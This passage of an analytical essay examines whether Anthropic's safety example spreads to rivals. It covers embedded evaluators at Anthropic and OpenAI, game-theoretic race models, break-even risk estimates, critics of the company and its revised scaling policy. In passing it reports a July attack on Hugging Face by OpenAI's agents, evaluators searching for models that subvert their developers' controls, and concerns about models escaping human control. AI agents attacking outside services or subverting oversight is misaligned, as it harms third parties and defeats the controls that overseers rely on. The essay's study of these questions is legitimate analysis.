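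OpenAI claims that its framework helped inspire the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic claims to have started the trend. Both companies probably helped, but the text of the commitments can't confirm either claim. It calls for thresholds and safeguards, which both companies' documents contained, so it doesn't show which document the governments had in mind.

Anthropic and METR probably gave governments a practice to ask for, and governments then set a deadline for most of the other companies to adopt it. If so, influence through regulators did more to spread the practice than competition for recruits or customers. Anthropic's commercial position can hardly explain the spread, because the company had only about $100 million of revenue in 2023, by Dubach's figures. Companies also adopted the type of document more reliably than any particular promise, and Anthropic later loosened its own promises.

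### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company host a team of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to its systems and staff much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to hosting a team whatever its rivals did.

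Amodei wanted evaluators to make pacing, the deliberate limiting of how fast or how far frontier AI capability advances, verifiable. Companies are unlikely to trust each other's promises to slow down if nobody can inspect what they do internally.

Altman answered within a day. He called evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk posted only that "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). It is unusual to agree with a competitor, but Musk did not promise to do anything.

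On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and workspace, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes, and kept the power to require some redactions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up any veto over what the six publish. In the summer, Anthropic could still have blocked METR's review of its risk report.

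OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how models misbehave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside them.

### What OpenAI copied

The terms of three of the arrangements can be set side by side.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
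| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, data and records, plus staff OpenAI has approved in advance | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | No company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
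| Redactions | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information |

The three arrangements are most alike in their redaction terms. In each, the company can keep information out of the published report, and the evaluators can tell readers when this affected their conclusions. Access differs far more. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI will decide whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

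Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls during training, testing and use inside OpenAI. If an employee not on the approved list contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

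OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. Its arrangements also have some strengths. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access.

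Goodfire is harder to count as an outside check. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes all four choices but concludes that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised.

The new terms are clearly better than OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications. It also reproduced a contract that treated anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential. Transluce has gained editorial control of its report, but the ban on publishing results about internal-only models closely resembles the old confidentiality clause.

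Anthropic's version also has a large gap. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could share their main conclusions freely, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable safety reason but also benefits the company commercially.

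Some critics doubt that either version is worth copying. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The comparison with bank supervisors does fail on authority, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's powers.

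Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify or falsify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A law that gave evaluators secure access could meet Gyges's objection but not Cotra's, because even a fully independent evaluator would still lack an agreed test.

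### Who caused the second spread

Altman's reply is better evidence of imitation than anything in the history of safety frameworks. He named Amodei, praised the idea and promised the same thing within a day. No known government deadline explains that timing. OpenAI is very unlikely to have made this promise, in these words and on that weekend, without Amodei's essay.

OpenAI presented the arrangements that followed as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. Anthropic cited both its own commitment and the accord in its announcement. Going by its stated reasons, OpenAI promised evaluators in response to Anthropic but arranged them to fulfil the government accord. Anthropic's example may also have influenced the accord, which came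 less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

OpenAI would also have had plenty of reason to let outsiders look at its training even if Anthropic had said nothing, because the same events had alarmed both companies. Amodei gave the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one of his two reasons for pacing. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after the misalignment incidents of 2026.

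The practice partly predated September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR's staff had been inside Anthropic for a month before Amodei proposed that everyone should have embedded evaluators. He added a public promise of continuing access, which gave other people a standard to hold OpenAI to.

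Anthropic's example therefore probably caused OpenAI's promise and may have brought OpenAI's November programme forward. The evidence that it caused the whole programme is much weaker. The speed of Altman's response somewhat supports Amodei's view that a leading company has more influence on its rivals, since in 2023, when Anthropic was small, OpenAI took three months to publish a comparable policy. But making a promise takes less time than writing a policy, and OpenAI was under far more pressure to respond after the summer's incidents.

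### Where the example did not spread

OpenAI has copied more of Anthropic's practice than most developers have. As of early December 2026, Google DeepMind does not appear to have announced embedded evaluators of its own. However, Google and Meta both took part in METR's pilot, so deep access for a limited time has spread somewhat further than continuing access. xAI and the Chinese developers did not take part.

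The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, an independent comparison from July 2025, shows a similar divide. Reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta and xAI each got a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek failed. Only the top three reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI describes outside testing of its o3 model by the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, with access to early versions and the final candidates.

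The grades reflect the reviewers' judgement, and a company that publishes little will score badly even if it does careful work in private. But publication is much of what the race to the top is supposed to encourage. Meta and xAI had published safety frameworks by then but were still far behind on testing. Zhipu received a failing grade even though it had signed the Seoul commitments.

Dubach proposes comparing how fast safety practices and capabilities spread. In May 2026, he judged that capabilities were spreading faster. He also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a more serious competitor for revenue and contracts. Amodei, by contrast, thinks leading makes the company's example stronger. Both effects could be real. Success makes a practice more visible and its safety record more persuasive, but it also gives rivals a reason to spend money on catching up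 rather than on copying the practice.

Government pressure is now extending part of the practice to companies that did not adopt it voluntarily. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies need not give auditors nearly as much access as employees have, so they could comply while doing much less than Amodei proposed. The agreement also leaves out the Chinese developers, over which the White House has no authority and which compete little with Anthropic for staff. Of the channels Amodei describes, published methods are probably the most likely to affect them.

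## Whether a careful leader lowers total risk or speeds up the race

A company that leads the field may set a stronger example, but it also speeds up the whole field. Amodei calls this "a real tension". He says Anthropic has spent six years trying to manage it and has made many mistakes.

The tension would be milder if a company could set its example from just behind the leader. After the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin included that comment in a list of complaints about the company. Amodei conceded, according to Mowshowitz, that Anthropic could have handled this better, but he also told Calvin that the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. A company can be at the frontier without being first, and one that believes it has to be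 first will find it very hard to slow down.

### What the race models assume and find

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and the winner takes everything. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

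Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also model how much a team minds a rival winning, which they call enmity, e. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind which team wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − g. Overtaking is worth about s − g to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The second team does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than g/e, so g/e is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving it a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is only 0.4, the same gap allows a safety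 level of 0.5.

Adding teams tends to shrink the leader's lead in skill. If each team's skill is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best team leads the second by an average of 1/3 with two teams and 1/4 with three. With full enmity, the third team raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 75%. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill and even about their own. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it would have to give up to win. This somewhat supports Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's evidence, which is that the details could speed up other developers.

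The e in g/e is the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's. Every team in the model wants to avoid disaster, but how badly the runner-up wants to overtake limits how careful the leader can be. A careful company could therefore do a lot of good by being content to stay in second place. OpenAI's Charter in effect promised zero enmity when it committed the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI.

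The model leaves out customers, laws and agreements, and it assumes that teams can't copy each other's safety methods. It therefore describes the pressure that a race to the top would have to overcome, but it can't be used to test whether such a race works.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield looked at what might relieve that pressure, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell later moved to Anthropic. They assumed that companies would do better if all were careful, but that each might gain by cutting corners. They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate under five conditions:

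- It trusts the others to cooperate too.
- It gains a lot if everyone cooperates.
- It loses little if it cooperates and the others don't.
- It gains little by cheating while the others cooperate.
- It does badly if nobody cooperates.

An invented example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a company values the outcome at 8 if it and its rival are both careful, 0 if only the company is careful, 6 if only the rival is careful, and 3 if neither is. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, the expected value of being careful is 8p and that of cutting corners is 6p + 3(1 − p). The company should be careful only if p is above 60%. If inspections reduce the value of cutting corners against a careful rival from 6 to 4, the threshold drops to about 43%.

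Askell, Brundage and Hadfield recommended joint research, more outside oversight and rewards for high standards. They also wanted to correct false beliefs that an arms race was under way, because a company that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race too. They argued from game theory and presented no data on how AI companies behave. But they pointed out that a company's conduct can raise or lower trust, which the previous model holds fixed.

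### A break-even calculation

Neither paper settles whether one more careful company makes the world safer. A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows what the answer depends on.

Suppose the industry has some chance of causing a disaster on the way to very powerful AI. A careful company's entry improves safety practices, which multiplies that chance by r, a number below 1. It also brings powerful AI forward by D years, leaving D fewer years for safety research. If research lowers the risk at a steady proportional rate k, entry multiplies the total risk by r × e^(kD). Entry lowers the total risk only if D is less than ln(1/r)/k.

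With r = 0.75, better practice removes a quarter of the risk. If research halves the risk every three years, the company can shorten the time the world has for research by about 15 months before it does more harm than good. If research halves the risk every year, the limit is only about 5 months.

| Effect of better practice on risk | Break-even if research halves risk every three years | Break-even if research halves risk every year |
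|---|---|---|
| Cut by 10% (r = 0.9) | 5.5 months | 1.8 months |
| Cut by 25% (r = 0.75) | 15 months | 5 months |
| Cut by 50% (r = 0.5) | 36 months | 12 months |

For instance, with a starting risk of 20% and the slower rate of research, better practice alone lowers the risk to 15%. If the company's entry also loses a year of safety research, the risk is 18.9%. If it loses two years, the risk is 23.8%, which is higher than if the company had never existed. Optimists about safety research have more reason to worry about speed, because they think each lost month would have reduced the risk more.

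The formula doesn't show how much r depends on the careful company's chance of building the decisive system first. If the company is half as likely as its rivals to cause a disaster but doesn't change how they behave, a 50% chance of building that system gives an r of 0.75. With a 20% chance, r rises to 0.9, and the break-even falls to 5.5 months even with slow research. So a company that only makes its own models safer has to be a serious contender to lower total risk much, and serious contenders are the companies that speed up the race.

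The calculation also assumes that a single decisive system either causes or prevents disaster. If every company's systems could cause a disaster, a careful company adds its own risk to everyone else's. Two companies with independent risks of 10% each create a combined risk of 19%, and a third company at 5% raises the total to 23%. To offset the risk it adds, the third company would have to persuade both rivals to reduce their risks to below about 7.7% each. Under this assumption, the case for a careful company depends almost entirely on its influence over others.

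D counts only the time lost because of the entrant. If cheaper computing and eager investors would have sped up the other companies anyway, D could be small even in a very fast race. The entrant may also raise k by publishing safety research that everyone uses.

When the time is lost also matters. Research on weak models may teach less than research on strong ones, so a company might reasonably give up a year early on in exchange for a few months near the end. If early research halves the risk every three years, losing a year of it multiplies the risk by 1.26. If research on near-final systems halves the risk every six months, a three-month pause at that stage multiplies it by 0.71. Together they lower the risk by about 11%, before counting any better practice. With a pause of only one month, the risk ends up about 12% higher.

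### What Anthropic told its early supporters

Anthropic once seemed to share the worry about D. It trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until after ChatGPT came out. If releasing Claude would have started the rush about seven months sooner, holding it back reduced risk by 13% at the slower rate of research and by 33% at the faster one. That is a sizeable benefit, though the delay lasted only until a competitor released a chatbot.

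Some early supporters assumed this caution was a lasting policy. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one reader said an employee had told them that the company wanted to be "near the front of the pack", so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the front, where it would worsen the race. The reader also noticed that the company's wording seemed to imply that Claude was still slightly ahead of the public state of the art when it was released.

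In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said its largest version beat GPT-4 on most common benchmarks. The writer Gwern Branwen then recalled a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022, from which he had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would release only second-best ones and let somebody else raise the public standard first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had a similar impression. But at least one person who studied the company's strategy before joining it never thought it had ruled out advancing the state of the art.

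No written promise has come to light. The closest public statement is in Anthropic's 2023 essay, where the company says it generally doesn't publish its capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress. That statement covers only publication and leaves the company free to release a better model. But several people describe the same understanding fairly independently, so Amodei probably did convey something like it, perhaps as a plan he felt free to change. That may be little comfort to anyone who gave money or took a job because of it.

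Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, describes the whole change in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so the account of the earlier stages is second-hand, but it matches what the outsiders remember.

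### How much the race has sped up

ChatGPT is the clearest case of one company's product speeding up its rivals. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red". Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI the next month and added a chatbot to its search engine. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta went from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to well over $200 billion in 2024. Not all of that was for AI, and some of it would have come without ChatGPT, but few people in the industry doubt that the launch brought a lot of spending forward.

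Anthropic was the follower in 2022, so it bears little of the blame for what happened then. It is more responsible for what came later, when its models competed for first place. The best measurement of its present speed is METR's November 2026 assessment, which estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure on Anthropic's version of a public capability index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

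*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to messier work.

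The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR offered two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration never happened.

A company that progresses at 1.9 times its old rate for a year ends up about eleven months ahead of its old trend. At 1.4 times, it ends up about five months ahead. Those figures fall in the same range as the break-even points in the table, but neither is a value for D unless the whole industry sped up as much as Anthropic, and only because of Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites METR's report as evidence that Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI has nearly doubled the pace of AI development.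 METR measured Anthropic's pace but did not estimate its effect on other companies' pace.

Google's account of its own pace would help separate the two, but that account has changed. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. Weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief now that Hassabis was its chair, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

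Both statements could be true, because things may have changed in those weeks, or because AI can do much of the work behind progress that still follows the old trend. If Google did begin to speed up after Anthropic, the evidence fits two explanations. Critics can say that Anthropic forced Google to speed up, and defenders can answer that useful AI assistants reached both companies at about the same time.

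A fast pace of development also doesn't necessarily mean immediate danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, although it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If racing does harm, it does so mostly by reducing the time available for research.

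### The critics and the replies

Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left around the end of August 2026, partly because of lost confidence that the world was better off with the company in it. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic has accelerated the race by pushing the frontier itself, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and by helping Chinese developers, who train their own models on Claude's answers.

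The letter's more original argument is about trust. Anthropic justifies staying ahead partly by saying that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors, especially OpenAI, because "the more charitable Anthropic becomes", the harder it is to justify its own speed on safety grounds. Staff who see themselves as altruists also have a personal reason to resist a more charitable view. Any agreement to slow down would need some trust, even with outside inspectors, since there will always be judgement calls.

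In the terms of the race models, Zarkesh describes a company whose strategy depends on high enmity, so it has trouble lowering it. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports the consequence for the race to the top, that Anthropic's example may have little effect on laboratories it doesn't trust or cooperate with. Altman's quick promise to copy Anthropic's evaluators is some evidence against this, since he made it to a competitor who had openly attacked his company's conduct.

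Anthropic's distrust could also be accurate. According to people who knew the Superalignment team's work, OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. OpenAI's arrangements for outside evaluators also fell short of what Altman had offered. Zarkesh shows that Anthropic has a motive to be too suspicious, which is a good reason to check its judgements of rivals but doesn't show that those judgements are wrong. The letter also gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its published research, its work on regulation and several sacrifices it made on its own.

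In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 tries to infer the company's plan from its actions. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control. It will then pause, spend its lead on alignment research, and go on to finish an "intelligence explosion", meaning runaway self-improvement. Finally, it would gamble on a pivotal act, a single decisive use of very powerful AI to end the danger. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, but first makes a more generous case for it than most critics do. CA23 argues that few other fully laid-out plans exist, and that this one might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible. The essay's case is also that Anthropic's models misbehave less than OpenAI's in ordinary use, that commercial success gives the company real influence over policy, and that Anthropic has probably made some of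 its competitors safer than they would otherwise have been.

CA23's main practical objection is that Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month. In the example above, giving up a year early helped if it gained three months near the end, but backfired if it gained one. The exact figures don't mean much, but a plan that relies on a final pause needs a lead long enough to do research in. A short lead also affects how Anthropic should use it, because if rivals are a few weeks behind, a pause that they join is far more useful than one that Anthropic takes alone. Amodei has not described his strategy in CA23's terms, and he explicitly rejects the idea of rushing to build safe AI first.

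Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, objects on moral grounds. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), he grants that he has no confident answer to whether it is right to build a deadly technology because you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". He faults Amodei for changing the subject when the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans.

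The break-even formula does not address Soares's argument, because the starting risk cancels out. The formula compares one race with another, so entering looks equally good whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 50%. But that chance matters a great deal when the alternative is no race at all. A company can be right that it improves the race and still be wrong to use its influence to win rather than to stop everyone. The laws and agreements Anthropic has backed indicate how hard it has tried to stop everyone.

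Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, has argued against relying on a race to the top at all. Voluntary standards reach only the companies willing to adopt them. Consistent with this objection, xAI and the Chinese developers lagged in adopting safety frameworks and outside evaluation. Adler also says in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) that many of the researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

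That need not mean Anthropic is the most careless company. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of building the decisive system and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It contributes a 6% chance of disaster. A rival that is twice as dangerous but has only a 20% chance of getting there first contributes 4%. The leader is more likely to cause a disaster even though it is the safer of the two. Anthropic told Nolan that it had set out to show that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially. In this example, that could be true, and the researchers Adler knows could still be right about which company is most likely to cause a disaster.

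On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a large group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories include Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce AI risk, announced that it had signed the statement. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and also signed, called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on self-improving AI.

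Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of faster AI development, signed the statement alongside the leaders of PauseAI, who want that development to stop. They can agree that Anthropic has too much power and too good a reputation while disagreeing about whether the race is dangerous. The statement is therefore strong evidence that the company has lost the trust of many prominent people, but weak evidence about total risk. The signatories acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they don't argue that those rivals would be slower or safer without Anthropic.

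### If the careful people had stayed out

Anthropic's defenders answer most of these critics by arguing that if careful people refuse to build frontier AI, less careful people will build the same technology with worse safeguards.

The answer assumes that the technology would have arrived at nearly the same time without Anthropic. That is plausible for a small company but much less so for one that has been among the leaders since 2024. The answer also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than whoever would have taken its place, and that it will stay so under commercial pressure. Finally, it assumes that Anthropic's founders had no better way of making AI safer, such as staying at OpenAI or campaigning for laws from outside the industry.

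Staying at OpenAI is the hardest of these to judge. The founders had led its work on GPT-3, so if they had stayed, OpenAI might have advanced faster but been more cautious. The fate of the Superalignment team suggests that safety researchers there could fail to get resources even when the company had publicly promised them. But they might have succeeded more often if a large group of senior colleagues had not left in 2021 to start a competitor.

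The reply is stronger as an argument against shutting Anthropic down today than as a defence of founding it. In 2021 the field had fewer serious competitors, so one more could change its pace. By late 2026, if CA23 is right about the lead, Anthropic's withdrawal would slow the frontier by perhaps a few weeks, and the company would give up whatever influence it has. Someone can therefore consistently believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake. Zarkesh comes close to this view. Zarkesh left with doubts about the company's net effect, but asked former colleagues to use its "extraordinary position" to cooperate with the rivals they distrust.

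## How the companies rewrote their own safety rules

The argument for having a careful company in the race assumes that the company will stay careful as competition intensifies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each revised their safety frameworks, and comparing the versions partly tests this assumption. As models grow stronger and revenue rises, the commitments should hold or tighten if competition raises standards, but loosen once they start to limit what the companies can do if competition lowers them.

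A company may loosen a safety rule because it gave in to pressure, because it drafted the rule badly, or because the danger turned out to be small. Timing helps to tell these cases apart, since a company may gain a lot by relaxing a rule just before a launch but gains little by relaxing one that won't apply for years. Knowing what the old rule would have required the company to do also helps.

### Anthropic's early revisions

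In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of ability, the company would either stop or have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

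The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reasons for each revision. These are some of the changes from the first two years:

| Date | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full tests at least every three months | At least every six months | Frequent tests crowded out better ones |
| October 2024 | A model able to copy itself and survive on its own triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing | At the levels first considered, this ability doesn't need the stricter safeguards |
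| October 2024 | No threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold added | Progress could outrun the company's ability to respond |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next level before building models at the current one | Review all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
| March 2025 | No separate threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Threshold added | Clarifies when models need more than ASL-3 |
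| May 2025 | ASL-3 security covers most sophisticated insiders | It covers none of them | Few employees could steal a model, and theft is not the main danger at this level |

Four of these changes loosened Anthropic's requirements and two tightened them. In October 2024 Anthropic also listed several ways it had broken its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These lapses were small, and a company trying to look perfect would not have published them. But Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by doubling it to six months.

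The timing of the May 2025 change looks worse. Anthropic relaxed its security standard just before it first had to meet it, since the change took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The stated reason is plausible, because the worry at that level was that large numbers of people might trick the model into helping them make weapons, and one dishonest employee adds little to that risk. Anthropic also applied the ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that the model needed them. So the rule did make the company adopt burdensome safeguards, though slightly weaker ones than it had promised.

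### Version 3 and the promise to pause alone

Anthropic's revenue grew from about $100 million in 2023 to about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3 and withdrew its promise to stop.

Anthropic now promises a shorter list of precautions regardless of what its rivals do. The list includes maintaining its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic moved the more demanding measures, such as security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

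Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise in anticipation of a conflict between caution and competition.

Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. Governments had also moved slowly, and a single company may be unable to put some safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which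 judged the highest of RAND's own security levels "currently not possible".

Anthropic was admitting that the race to the top had fallen short. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time its rules became very burdensome, its example and evidence would have persuaded governments and rivals to accept similar burdens. Other companies copied the type of document, but they did not create conditions in which Anthropic thought it could keep its promise.

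The promise always had an escape clause, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's earlier versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless "bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under these versions, Anthropic started with strict rules and could loosen them if rivals were careless. Version 3 starts with weaker rules, which Anthropic tightens if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

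Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, but Anthropic has not yet matched them.

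That leaves out a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead is less than a month, a close race is also the most likely case. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" even then, and a revision in April made clear that it could still do so. But a company is always free to be careful, so this adds no constraint. Mowshowitz took the October 2026 share prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

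Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, at first disliked the new version. They argued that a launch that broke the old promise would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They thought a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse, and they noted that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was firmer than it was, given its escape clause. They wanted the new version to promise minimum staffing or investment for safety, which would also have given outsiders information they lack about Anthropic's budget.

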